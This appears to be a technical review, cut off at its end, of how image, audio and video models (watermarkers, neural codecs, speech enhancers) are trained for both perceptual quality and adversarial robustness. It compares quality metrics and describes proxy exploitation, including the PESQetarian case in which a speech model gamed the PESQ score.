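# Perceptual quality and adversarial robustness as joint training goals for image, audio and video models

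## Background: media models, attackers and training losses

Many neural networks for images, audio and video need both perceptual quality and adversarial robustness. Perceptual quality is how good the output seems to the people who see or hear it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working when someone alters the signal to cause failure, within a stated limit on the size of the change. Google, for example, hides a watermark in the images its AI models generate so that software can recognise them later. The watermark fails if viewers notice it or if anyone can remove it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than ten billion images and video frames carry the watermark.

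Perceptual quality and robustness conflict because a stronger watermark is harder to remove but easier to see. It is difficult to say how much of this conflict is unavoidable, because crude quality measures and badly set-up training can produce the same results.

### Four kinds of system

A watermarking model consists of two networks, an embedder that adds a short message to a picture and an extractor that reads the message back. Suppose an image service writes an identification code into every picture it generates. A newspaper that later receives one of these pictures, cropped and saved as a JPEG, can run the extractor to learn where it came from. Quality here means that people do not notice the change the embedder made. An attacker may try to remove the mark, or to forge it so that a genuine, embarrassing photograph seems to have come from the service. Gowal and colleagues also list stealing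 the model and extracting its secret keys as attacker goals. The system fails if people can see the mark, if the message is lost, or if the extractor finds a mark on a picture that the service never marked.

Nobody in the newspaper story intended to damage the mark. The ability to survive such ordinary handling is called edit robustness. Security is broader and means resistance to an adversary's aims, including removing, detecting or forging the hidden signal. Claims about robustness to attack or security need a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

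To compress a picture, a neural codec uses an encoder network to turn it into a compact list of numbers, then rounds the numbers so they take less space to store. A decoder network rebuilds the picture from the rounded numbers. According to Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, JPEG AI is the first standard of this kind. Quality here mostly means fidelity, or how closely the output matches a particular original. If a photo-sharing site adopted such a codec, an attacker could upload a picture with an added pattern, too faint to notice, that ruins the decoded picture or enlarges the compressed file. Bychkov and colleagues define both kinds of attack. They also point out that some ordinary photographs cause severe artefacts in JPEG AI, and that a few of these look much like the results of an attack. For that reason, *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a review of the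 field, treats attacks as stress tests that are worth running even where nobody expects malice.

Restoration and enhancement models estimate a clean signal from a damaged one, as when a hearing aid suppresses street noise. The user usually has no clean original to compare with, so naturalness often matters most, meaning how hard the output is to tell from real media when no original is shown. A failure can change what the output says as well as how it sounds. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, added noise to recordings and got enhancement models to output a different sentence from the one the speaker had said. They used a model of human hearing to hide the noise under louder parts of the recording. This danger came with the better models, because traditional filters are hardly expressive enough to be steered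 this way.

With protective perturbations, the defender rather than the attacker adds the small change, and the network it disturbs belongs to someone else. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) gave artists a tool that adds a barely visible "cloak" to a picture before they post it. The attacker is a mimic who copies an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator, which means training it further on a handful of the artist's works. The cloak fails if the mimic still succeeds or if the cloak spoils the picture. In the group's surveys, 92% of artists found the cloaks small enough not to disrupt the value of the art. The equivalent for speech leaves the speaker recognisable to listeners but prevents a cloned voice from convincing people or speaker-verification software.

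The mimic can respond by cleaning the file before training on it, which is called purification. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found existing voice protections vulnerable to purification. For art, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong purification removes most of the protection. It also reports that, even without purification, the same method at the same strength protects some artworks far better than others, so a method that works well on average may leave a particular picture unprotected.

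### What training does

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by adjusting them to reduce the loss, a single number that is low when the output is good. For two of their speech models, Makarov and colleagues used a simple loss. They split the sound into small cells of time and frequency, squared the difference between the model's output and the clean recording in each cell, and added up the squares.

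The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step the other way and repeats this over many examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. No person looks or listens at any point in this loop.

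An attacker with a copy of the network can use the same arithmetic to adjust the input instead of the parameters. Makarov and colleagues started from a change $\delta$ of zero and defined a loss that is low when the output resembles the attacker's chosen sentence. They then took 150 gradient steps on $\delta$, shrinking it whenever it exceeded its size limit. The attack worked best with no limit, but the added noise was then clearly audible, so attackers also have to consider perceptual quality.

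A change found in this way does far more damage than random noise of similar size. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) tests models that enlarge a picture with the help of a second, reference picture. At the same size limit, random noise did little harm, while adversarial changes lowered the PSNR of three of the models by between 3.6 and 10.6 dB. PSNR is a fidelity score, and a higher value means a closer match. Good results on noise or JPEG compression are therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

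When a model has several requirements, the usual approach is to give each its own loss and add them up, with a multiplier in front of each. The multiplier is the loss weight. In the simplest watermarking case,

$$L = L_{\text{message}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{quality}}$$

and a larger $\lambda$ makes training give up more of the message for the same gain in quality. Weights are easy to misread. The component losses have different units, so a weight of 0.001 does not mean that engineers care a thousandth as much about that requirement.

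No formula computes whether people will notice a change, so training uses a proxy for that requirement, a computable score such as squared error. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) points out that squared error penalises a change in a smooth sky as much as one in rough texture, although people notice the one in the sky much more easily. Gowal and colleagues trust automated scores mainly for comparing candidate models and rely on human raters to judge invisibility. Robustness has proxies too, since a list of simulated edits stands in for whatever people will do to the file. Proxy exploitation occurs when optimisation improves a proxy score without better meeting the requirement.

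### HiDDeN and the two meanings of "adversarial"

Most current watermarking models descend from *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), which trained the whole watermarking process together, where earlier systems had used neural networks for only one stage. The embedder hides a message in a picture. An attack layer, which Zhu and colleagues call a noise layer, then damages the marked picture with a simulated edit such as a crop or a blur, and the extractor is trained to read the message from the damaged picture. Gradients flow back from the extractor through the simulated edit into the embedder, so the embedder learns to place the message where the edit does not destroy it. JPEG compression includes a rounding step that blocks gradients, so training used a smooth imitation of it.

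Bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the extractor reads correctly, depended heavily on the attack layer. A model trained without one scored 50% under real JPEG compression, no better than guessing. Training with simulated JPEG raised the score to 85%.

*HiDDeN* also contains a third network, a discriminator, which learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while the embedder learns to fool it. The full loss for watermarking was

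$$L = L_{\text{message}} + 0.7 \, L_{\text{squared error}} + 0.001 \, L_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The pictures had visible artefacts without the discriminator, and Zhu and colleagues saw none with it. They support this with sample pictures rather than a viewing test.

The term "adversarial training" has two meanings in this field. It can mean training against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real media from model output. Souček and colleagues use this sense in the subtitle of *Pixel Seal*, where "adversarial-only training" means that a discriminator is their only quality loss. Gowal and colleagues instead use the term for training on changes chosen to cause failure, and describe the problem as largely unsolved. Bychkov and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They describe a codec called HiFiC as trained adversarially against a discriminator, rank it among the codecs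 most vulnerable to adversarial attack, and mention in a footnote that they could find no public codec trained with adversarial training in the second sense. In this report, a quality loss that comes from a discriminator is called a discriminator loss, and "adversarial training" refers only to training against an attacker.

A discriminator gives no protection against an attacker, because it scores appearance and does not attempt to erase the message. It may well weaken the watermark, since Souček and colleagues observe that robustness falls as the discriminator gets better at removing visible artefacts.

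The attack layer in *HiDDeN* draws its edits at random and does not search for the most damaging one. It therefore trains the model for edit robustness and is not adversarial training either, despite its name. A separate test in *HiDDeN*, on secret messages, shows how much detection depends on the threat model. Detection software with access to the trained network recognised marked pictures 98% of the time. With access only to five other networks, trained the same way from different random starts, it did no better than chance.

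### The conflict and the frontier

For many watermarking models the embedder's work comes down to one addition:

$$x_w = x + \alpha w$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $w$ is the pattern that carries the message, $\alpha$ is a number that sets the pattern's strength, and $x_w$ is the marked picture. Suppose a mid-grey pixel has the value 0.50, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the pattern's value there is 0.1. The pixel becomes 0.52 if $\alpha = 0.2$, which few people would notice, and 0.60 if $\alpha = 1$.

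If $w = 0$, the marked picture is identical to the original, so any loss that compares the two is at its minimum, but the extractor can recover the message no better than by chance. A very strong $w$ survives heavy distortion but is plainly visible. Training on either loss alone therefore produces a useless system, and the result depends on how training combines them.

A loss meant to preserve quality can stop a model from learning a watermark at all. When Souček and colleagues added a squared-error loss with a weight of 0.1, little changed, but with a weight of 1.0 the model stayed at 50% bit accuracy. *HiDDeN* shows a milder conflict between quality and robustness. Its model trained without edits reached a PSNR of 44.6 dB in the brightness channel, while the model trained on all the edits reached 33.6 dB, or roughly thirteen times the squared error. These results come from one architecture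 with one set of weights, and a better model might lose less quality.

Three hypothetical watermarking models illustrate the distinction. Visibility is a JND score, where 1 means that 75% of observers notice the mark.

| Invented model | Visibility (lower is better) | Bit accuracy after edits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 85% |
| B | 0.5 | 96% |
| C | 0.6 | 80% |

C is more visible than A and B and loses more of the message, so there is no reason to use C. The choice between A and B depends on the job. A camera maker might want A, and a service that marks throwaway generated images might accept B. Among these three, A and B form the frontier, the set of models whose quality nobody can raise without losing robustness, or the reverse.

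If an engineer retrains A with a lower weight on quality and gets B, she has moved along the frontier and shown only that the trade-off exists. If a new method instead yields a model with a visibility of 0.2 and a bit accuracy of 96%, the frontier moves, and A and B are no longer on it. If the engineer turns C into A, she has repaired a bad model, and the frontier stays where it was. A frontier drawn from trained models shows only what people have achieved so far, so showing that no future model can pass it requires a proof.

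*Pixel Seal* reports tests on 100 photographs. Souček and colleagues varied how strongly they amplified the mark before passing it to the discriminator. Their three versions had JND scores of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.30, with bit accuracies of 96%, 94% and 86% after combined cropping, JPEG compression and a brightness change. This looks like movement along a frontier, though the JND scores come from a model fitted to user-study data and so are themselves a proxy. Another version, trained only at a fixed 256×256 pixels, had a JND score of 0.45 and a bit accuracy of 68%. Training at larger and varied sizes recovered 26 percentage points without making the mark more visible. Someone who had trained only the fixed-size version might have wrongly blamed the lost bits on the demand for invisibility.

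## Measuring perceptual quality so that a model can be trained on it

Fidelity, naturalness and imperceptibility each require a different comparison, so no single loss can measure perceptual quality. Engineers have to decide which of these an application needs before they choose a loss.

### Fidelity, naturalness and imperceptibility

Fidelity is high when some distance $d(x, y)$ between the original $x$ and the output $y$ is small. A model's outputs are natural if people who see them mixed with real media can only guess which are which. A change is imperceptible in a given viewing test if people detect it no more often than chance would predict, so whether a change is imperceptible depends on how people look at it.

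Any of the three can hold without the other two. Suppose a codec reproduces an AI-generated picture of a six-fingered hand exactly, except for one bright speck on a plain background. Fidelity is high, but the hand looks fake and viewers notice the speck. If a restoration model turns a blurred face into a sharp photograph of somebody else, the picture looks natural but has poor fidelity, and the sitter's friends will notice the change immediately. Or suppose an image service adds a slightly warm tint to every picture it generates, including one of a bicycle with melted wheels. The tint alters every pixel and the bicycle looks fake, but users don't notice the change because they never see the untinted version.

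Gowal and colleagues ran two kinds of viewing test, one with the original picture for comparison and one without. During development, team members saw the original and the marked picture side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%. Outside raters saw only one version of each picture and looked for artefacts. The team called the watermark invisible if raters did not find artefacts significantly more often in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. The second test is closer to what users experience, but it is easier to pass, especially in a small study, which may miss a real difference.

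A watermark can alter an AI-generated image more than a photograph because the user has no original to compare the generated image with. If the watermark slightly moves the edge of a cloud, the user sees only the altered version. A photographer has seen the scene and made choices about it, so Souček and colleagues want a camera's watermark to be minimal, ideally comparable to the sensor's own noise. The extra allowance for generated images doesn't fully apply when someone uploads a photograph and asks a model to replace only the background, because that person has an original of everything else.

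### Squared error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Subtract one from the other, square each difference and take the average:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixel values and 255 is the largest value in an ordinary 8-bit picture. PSNR puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale and adds no information.

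In a greyscale picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, raising every pixel by 1 grey level gives an MSE of $1^2 = 1$. Changing only 1% of the pixels, by 10 levels each, gives the same MSE, $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$, so both altered pictures have a PSNR of 48.13 dB. Nobody is likely to notice the first change, which makes the whole picture very slightly brighter. The second may be plain to see if the altered pixels form a 100 × 100 square in a clear sky.

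PSNR ignores where an error falls, what surrounds it and whether neighbouring errors form a pattern. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) uses blur as its example of this weakness, because people find the change large although the squared error is small.

Using a higher power than 2 makes concentrated errors count for more. If we raise each error to the fourth power, average the results and take the fourth root, the faint overall change still scores 1, but the square in the sky now scores about 3.2. The formula still gives the same score to a square in the sky and the same square in a hedge.

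### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is good at extracting structure from a scene. Their measure, SSIM (structural similarity), compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. In each window it computes the average brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$, which reflects contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places:

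$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The picture's score is the average over all positions of the sliding window, and training uses $1 - \text{SSIM}$ as the loss.

That last average gives SSIM much of the same problem as PSNR. Suppose the sky in the example has a uniform grey level of 180 and the windows are 11 pixels wide. Brightening everything by 1 level gives an SSIM of 0.99998. The square lowers the SSIM to about 0.70 in the windows that straddle its edge, but these are fewer than 1% of all windows, so the whole picture still scores about 0.999.

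SSIM also weighs detail differently from people. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 measures in the way vision laboratories test people. They gave each measure a plain grey image and the same image with a faint striped patch, varied the patch's contrast and stripe width, and compared the responses with human detection thresholds. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, about two to four cycles per degree of the visual field, but SSIM responded most strongly to the finest stripes. MS-SSIM, which repeats the calculation on shrunken copies of the image, came much closer to human sensitivity.

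### LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues took their measure from networks that had learned to recognise objects. Such a network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, each of which shows where the picture contains some pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a kind of texture. To compute LPIPS, pass both pictures through the network, take the feature maps at several depths, and normalise them so that no layer dominates merely because its numbers are large. Then compute the MSE between matching maps, multiply each result by a learned weight and add everything up. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes this as

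$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\text{MSE}\big(\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j,\ \tilde{y}^{(i)}_j\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th normalised feature map at depth $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight.

The weights were trained on data from a collection of 484,000 human judgments. For each judgment, a person saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds.

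Texture tends to hide changes, an effect called masking. When Hammou and colleagues placed the striped patch on top of another pattern, people needed a stronger patch to detect it. LPIPS reproduced this effect well, although it wasn't trained on such data. PSNR and SSIM hardly responded to the background pattern.

LPIPS is also limited by how Zhang and colleagues built it. Choosing the closer of two distorted patches is a different task from spotting one faint mark in a large photograph. LPIPS also averages over positions, so a small blemish can have little effect on the score. Gowal and colleagues add that learned measures are biased towards the kind of picture their developers used, usually natural photographs. Logos, pixel art, slow gradients and sparse drawings are rare in those collections, and some of these are among the hardest pictures to mark invisibly.

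It is less clear how well LPIPS handles colour. *MT-Mark* (2025), a paper on image watermarking, argues that LPIPS misses subtle colour shifts. Hammou and colleagues found that LPIPS gives colour differences too much weight compared with differences in brightness. Both may be right, since Hammou and colleagues tested strong contrasts, but neither supports relying on LPIPS to measure a watermark's tint.

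### The JND map

A JND map estimates how large a change each pixel can hide. "JND" stands for just-noticeable difference. A common version starts with two allowances for each pixel. The brightness allowance $B$ is larger in very dark and very bright areas than in mid-grey ones. The texture allowance $T$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Because the two effects overlap, the formula adds them and subtracts part of the smaller one:

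$$J = B + T - 0.3\,\min(B, T)$$

For a pixel in a smooth sky, with $B = 3$ grey levels and $T = 0$, the map gives $J = 3$. For a pixel in long grass, with $B = 3$ and $T = 10$, it gives $12.1$. A watermarking model rescales the map to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies its pattern by it:

$$x_w = x + \alpha\,\big(w \odot J(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The same pattern is now about four times weaker in the sky than in the grass. The map is therefore part of the embedder's output and applies to every picture, rather than being a loss that training can trade off against other losses.

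*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) compared using a JND map with using several losses. A model trained with MSE as its only quality loss had high PSNR and SSIM, but its pictures often showed visible artefacts. Adding LPIPS and a discriminator loss removed the artefacts only at weights high enough to make message decoding less accurate. A JND map reduced the artefacts substantially and left decoding about as accurate as before. PSNR and SSIM were similar across the comparison, so they don't explain the improvement. In tests by Souček and colleagues, removing the JND map from *Pixel Seal* raised the visibility score from 0.44 to 1.34.

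The map depends only on the original picture, not on the pattern the embedder adds, so a faint regular grid and random noise of the same strength get the same allowance. People notice the grid more easily. The formula also doesn't account for the screen or for a viewer who zooms in.

### The discriminator hinge loss

The discriminator $D$ gives a high score to pictures that look unmarked and a low score to pictures that look marked. Souček and colleagues train it with a hinge loss, which stops rewarding a score once it is clearly on the right side:

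$$L_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - D(x)) + \max(0,\ 1 + D(x_w))\big], \qquad L_{\text{discriminator}} = -D(x_w)$$

If an original scores 1.2, it adds nothing to $L_D$, because 1.2 is above 1. If the marked picture scores 0.3, its term is $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$, and half of that, 0.65, is added to $L_D$. The next training step pushes the marked picture's score down towards $-1$. The embedder minimises the loss on the right, so it changes its pattern to push the same score up.

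This is the only loss described so far that can learn about a new kind of artefact during training, but it does not compare the marked picture with its original. Souček and colleagues warn that a picture can satisfy the discriminator and still deviate significantly from the photograph the user took, so they also limit the strength of the pattern and use a JND map. The loss does not penalise anything the discriminator fails to detect. The score also has no fixed scale, because $D$ changes throughout training. A value of 0.3 means different things in different runs, so the score is no use for comparing two finished models.

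### What video adds

A video can flicker badly even when each frame looks excellent on its own. Suppose a model saves time by marking only every third frame, with an MSE of 1 in each marked frame. Averaged over all frames, the MSE falls to one third and the PSNR rises from 48.13 to 52.90 dB. But at 24 frames per second, the mark appears and disappears eight times a second, and according to Hammou and colleagues, people are most sensitive to flicker at 8 Hz. Souček and colleagues likewise warn that marking only some frames causes distracting flicker unless the mark is fully imperceptible.

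A simple loss for flicker compares how the two videos change from one frame to the next:

$$L_{\text{flicker}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,i}\big[(y_{t,i} - y_{t-1,i}) - (x_{t,i} - x_{t-1,i})\big]^2$$

Here $t$ indexes the frames, $i$ indexes the pixels, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. An error that is the same in every frame cancels out, so this loss needs a per-frame loss as well. It also penalises the fastest flicker most, even though people can't see flicker fast enough to blend into a steady image.

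Established video measures do little better. Hammou and colleagues tested each video measure on a disc that pulsed at different rates and compared the results with human thresholds. Only two, FovVideoVDP and ColorVideoVDP, predicted sensitivity to flicker, but the popular VMAF did not. This is partly because most video measures use only a couple of frames at a time, too few to distinguish slow flicker from fast.

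### What audio adds

Comparing two recordings sample by sample can be a very poor way to measure how different they sound. Turning a recording's waveform upside down normally leaves it sounding the same, but the error is twice the size of the signal, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB. Training therefore often compares spectrograms, which show how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency.

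A spectrogram depends on the length of the window used to compute it. At 48,000 samples per second, a window of 256 samples lasts about 5 milliseconds. It locates a click precisely but separates frequencies only in steps of about 190 Hz. A window of 2,048 samples has steps of about 23 Hz but blurs events over 43 milliseconds. A multi-scale spectral distance uses several lengths and adds up the differences:

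$$L_{\text{spectral}} = \sum_{s}\big\lVert\,|S_s(x)| - |S_s(y)|\,\big\rVert_1$$

where $|S_s(x)|$ is the spectrogram of $x$ with window length $s$, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. Many versions add the same comparison on a logarithmic scale so that quiet sounds count. The distance ignores phase, the exact alignment of the waves, and some phase errors are audible, such as a smeared drum hit.

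*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, also measures integrated loudness under the broadcasting standard ITU-R BS.1770. The standard filters the signal to approximate the ear's sensitivity, measures its power in short blocks, leaves out silent passages and reports one level for the whole recording. Measuring loudness detects changes in volume that waveform scores do not isolate. For example, the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, a common waveform score, is perfect for a copy at half the volume. However, measuring loudness does not detect a crackle that leaves the overall level unchanged. The benchmark also uses PESQ, a standard predictor of speech quality.

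Auditory masking is the counterpart of texture in a picture. A loud sound hides a quieter one that is close to it in time and frequency. A hearing model computes a threshold $M_{t,f}$ for each moment and frequency, and the loss counts only the added sound $A_{t,f}$ that rises above it:

$$L_{\text{masking}} = \sum_{t,f}\max(0,\ A_{t,f} - M_{t,f})$$

The threshold assumes a typical listener and playback volume, so someone with headphones who turns up a quiet passage may hear sounds the formula classes as inaudible.

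### How well the measures agree with people

Souček and colleagues scored nine watermarking models on the same 1,000 AI-generated images. One of their measures, CVVDP (ColorVideoVDP), combines a model of the eye's sensitivity to contrast and colour with assumptions about the screen and viewing distance. Their JND score comes from a regressor (a model that predicts a number) that Meta trained on an internal user study. Unlike the JND map, the regressor rates a finished picture. The watermarking models are listed in order of JND score.

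| Model | JND score (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower) | SSIM (higher) | CVVDP (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-P | 0.19 | 49.0 | 0.0018 | 0.9908 | 9.94 |
| InvisMark | 0.26 | 46.6 | 0.0020 | 0.9823 | 9.93 |
| Pixel Seal | 0.34 | 48.9 | 0.0013 | 0.9905 | 9.87 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 0.45 | 48.7 | 0.0012 | 0.9958 | 9.84 |
| WAM | 0.95 | 41.4 | 0.0344 | 0.9760 | 9.72 |
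| Video Seal 0.0 | 1.07 | 53.7 | 0.0039 | 0.9989 | 9.85 |
| MBRS | 1.59 | 46.3 | 0.0049 | 0.9928 | 9.54 |
| TrustMark-Q | 1.66 | 43.3 | 0.0022 | 0.9886 | 9.73 |
| CIN | 1.93 | 44.3 | 0.0274 | 0.9894 | 9.51 |

Video Seal 0.0 has the best PSNR by almost 5 dB and the best SSIM, but its JND score, where lower is better, is 1.07, against 0.34 for Pixel Seal. Souček and colleagues attribute this to small, very visible artefacts that barely affect an average over the whole image. LPIPS can also be misleading. TrustMark-Q scores almost as well on it as InvisMark, but has a JND score of 1.66, against 0.26 for InvisMark.

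A rank correlation shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the models, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The correlations with the JND score, calculated from the table, are 0.88 for CVVDP, 0.63 for LPIPS, 0.53 for PSNR and exactly 0 for SSIM. These figures are based on only nine models, and because the user study is internal, outsiders cannot check how well the regressor predicts what viewers notice.

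Studies with human ratings of faint distortions are more common for compression than for watermarks. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of 300 compressed images, made from five source pictures with six codecs. To make tiny differences visible, some of the tests enlarged the pictures, doubled the errors and flickered between each compressed image and its original. The ratings are in JND units, but 1 JND here means that half of all observers notice the difference, whereas in *Pixel Seal* it means that 75% do.

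For the 115 images at or below 1 JND, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.86 for SSIM, 0.85 for CVVDP, 0.81 for LPIPS and 0.78 for PSNR. SSIM and PSNR did much better here than in the watermark table, probably because compression tends to spread small errors over much of the picture, so averaging does less harm. Some newer learned measures did far worse, including DISTS (0.43) and TOPIQ (0.02). Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that most learned measures had few nearly perfect pictures in their training data.

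Ranking images correctly is also easier than deciding whether a change is visible. Even CVVDP's score differed from the human rating by more than that rating's margin of error on 70% of the 115 images. This supports Google's reliance on human raters to judge whether a change is visible.

How a measure combines local errors also matters. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* recommends reporting a measure called FLIP beside PSNR, because averages hide structured marks in flat regions. FLIP maps the differences a viewer would notice when switching between two pictures. Mohammadi and colleagues found it among the weakest measures, with a correlation of 0.52 near the threshold of visibility and 0.15 above it, but they had reduced each map to its mean, which discards the location information that makes the map useful. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*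 (2026) tested an alternative to averaging on light fields, which are sets of views of one scene from slightly different positions. Scoring each set by its worst view brought LPIPS and DISTS clearly closer to human ratings, though PSNR often did best with the plain average.

Quality measures can also overrate images produced by neural networks. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) collected human ratings of images compressed with JPEG AI. CVVDP matched these ratings best overall, but it and most other measures overestimated the quality of JPEG AI's images. A developer who used these measures to compare a neural codec with a conventional one would tend to favour the neural codec.

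## How models exploit quality measures

A quality measure that slightly overrates neural codecs does more harm as a training loss than as an evaluation metric, because training keeps changing the model to raise the score, even when the gains come only from growing errors in the measure.

### A test for proxy exploitation

Suppose we could write the score of an output $y$ as

$$s(y) = q(y) + e(y)$$

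where $q$ is the quality people would report and $e$ is the measure's error. The gradient of $s$ doesn't separate the two. If a change lowers $q$ by 0.2 and raises $e$ by 1.0, the score rises by 0.8 and training makes the change.

A case counts as proxy exploitation if the score rises, people do not judge the outputs to be better, and optimising the score caused the gap. In image generation this is usually called "reward hacking", which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse. That definition leaves out the cause, and researchers need a control to establish it, normally the same model trained without the score. The comparison of nine watermarking models had no such control, so researchers cannot tell from it whether training on a pixel-error loss caused the visible artefacts of Video Seal 0.0.

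Noise in a quality metric is a milder problem than exploitation. A noisy metric overrates some pictures and underrates others, so averaging scores over more pictures reduces the error. Averaging doesn't help against exploitation, because training pushes all the outputs towards the same error.

In an outside attack, someone tries to make a metric fail, as when a seller doctors a finished video to win a benchmark. Proxy exploitation can happen without anyone intending it, and it may mislead the model's own developer. An attacker also usually has to keep the change small enough to escape notice, while a model in training has no such limit unless the developer imposes one.

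### The PESQetarian

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, deliberately trained speech enhancement models to maximise PESQ and then asked people to listen to the results. PESQ is a standard from 2001 that predicts how listeners would rate speech sent over a telephone system. It brings the clean recording and the processed one to the same level and aligns them in time. It then converts both into an approximation of what the ear registers at each moment and frequency, adds up the differences and maps the total to a rating scale. The International Telecommunication Union has withdrawn the standard in favour of a successor, POLQA, but researchers still commonly rank enhancement models by PESQ.

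Some steps in PESQ have no usable gradient, so the researchers trained on torch-pesq, a slightly modified version that does. They trained the same network architecture in three ways. One model minimised squared error, and another, the PESQetarian, maximised PESQ. The third had the loss

$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{PESQ}} + 0.1 \times 0.5\,L_{\text{SDR}}$$

The last term rewards distortion by pushing down the SI-SDR, the ratio of the energy in the part of the output that matches the clean speech to the energy in everything else. The aim was to find out how badly a recording could be distorted and still get a good PESQ score.

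| Recording | PESQ (higher is better) | SI-SDR (higher) | POLQA (higher) | Word errors by a speech recogniser (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 8.4 dB | 3.11 | 8.3% |
| Squared-error model | 2.78 | 18.8 dB | 3.87 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | −19.8 dB | 1.46 | 8.5% |

A PESQ of 3.82 would have looked like a state-of-the-art result. An SI-SDR of −19.8 dB means the part of the output that doesn't match the clean speech has about 95 times the energy of the part that does. That figure alone wouldn't prove the speech sounded bad, since SI-SDR also penalises phase errors that people may not hear. The speech recogniser made only slightly more mistakes on this output than on the noisy original.

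The listening test gives much stronger evidence. Ten audio experts rated five unlabelled versions of each of ten recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. The versions were the clean recording, the noisy one, and the output of each of the three models. The experts preferred the squared-error model to the two models trained on PESQ, and rated both of those below the noisy original. The PESQetarian came last, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. Ten listeners are too few to detect a small difference, but making recordings sound worse is a serious failure for a noise remover. The squared-error model serves as the control, so this case meets all three conditions.

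The model trained to distort put a click at the start of each recording, so loud that the speech after it was inaudible by comparison. The researchers cut the click out before the listening test. They also tried the click on its own by replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with the number 666 and changing nothing else. This "model" with a single parameter achieved a PESQ of 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

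The click works because PESQ estimates the level of a recording from the sum of its squared samples. Suppose a three-second recording has 16,000 samples per second, and a typical sample has a size of 0.1. The sum is then $48{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 480$. The click adds $666^2$, or about 443,600, so the measured power rises more than 900-fold and the level alignment turns the whole recording down by a factor of about 30. This turns the noise down too, so PESQ severely underestimates the disturbance. The click does not lower the score, because PESQ analyses sound in windows that fade in from zero and multiplies the first sample by zero. Putting a click there goes against the PESQ application guide, which recommends at least half a second of silence at either end of a recording.

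The researchers repaired the flaw by replacing the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. One extreme value among 48,000 hardly changes a percentile, so the click had almost no effect on the repaired version. Its scores still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ scores on the test set. This test compared the scores with PESQ rather than with listeners' ratings, so any loss of agreement with listeners is unknown, though probably small.

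Other loopholes remained, including the one the PESQetarian exploited. The researchers also exploited PESQ without a neural network, by directly adjusting the samples of six noisy recordings to improve the score from torch-pesq, an approximation of PESQ. They left the first and last few hundred samples unchanged to rule out a click. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and SI-SDR from 8.5 to 0.5 dB. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the torch-pesq loss was still improving, because the optimisation was by then exploiting differences between the two measures.

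### PESQ as one loss among several

The PESQetarian was trained on PESQ alone, which few developers do. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested the more common practice of adding a PESQ term to other losses. They compared versions of two existing enhancement systems on a test set that matched the training data and on a harder one, EARS-WHAM, that did not.

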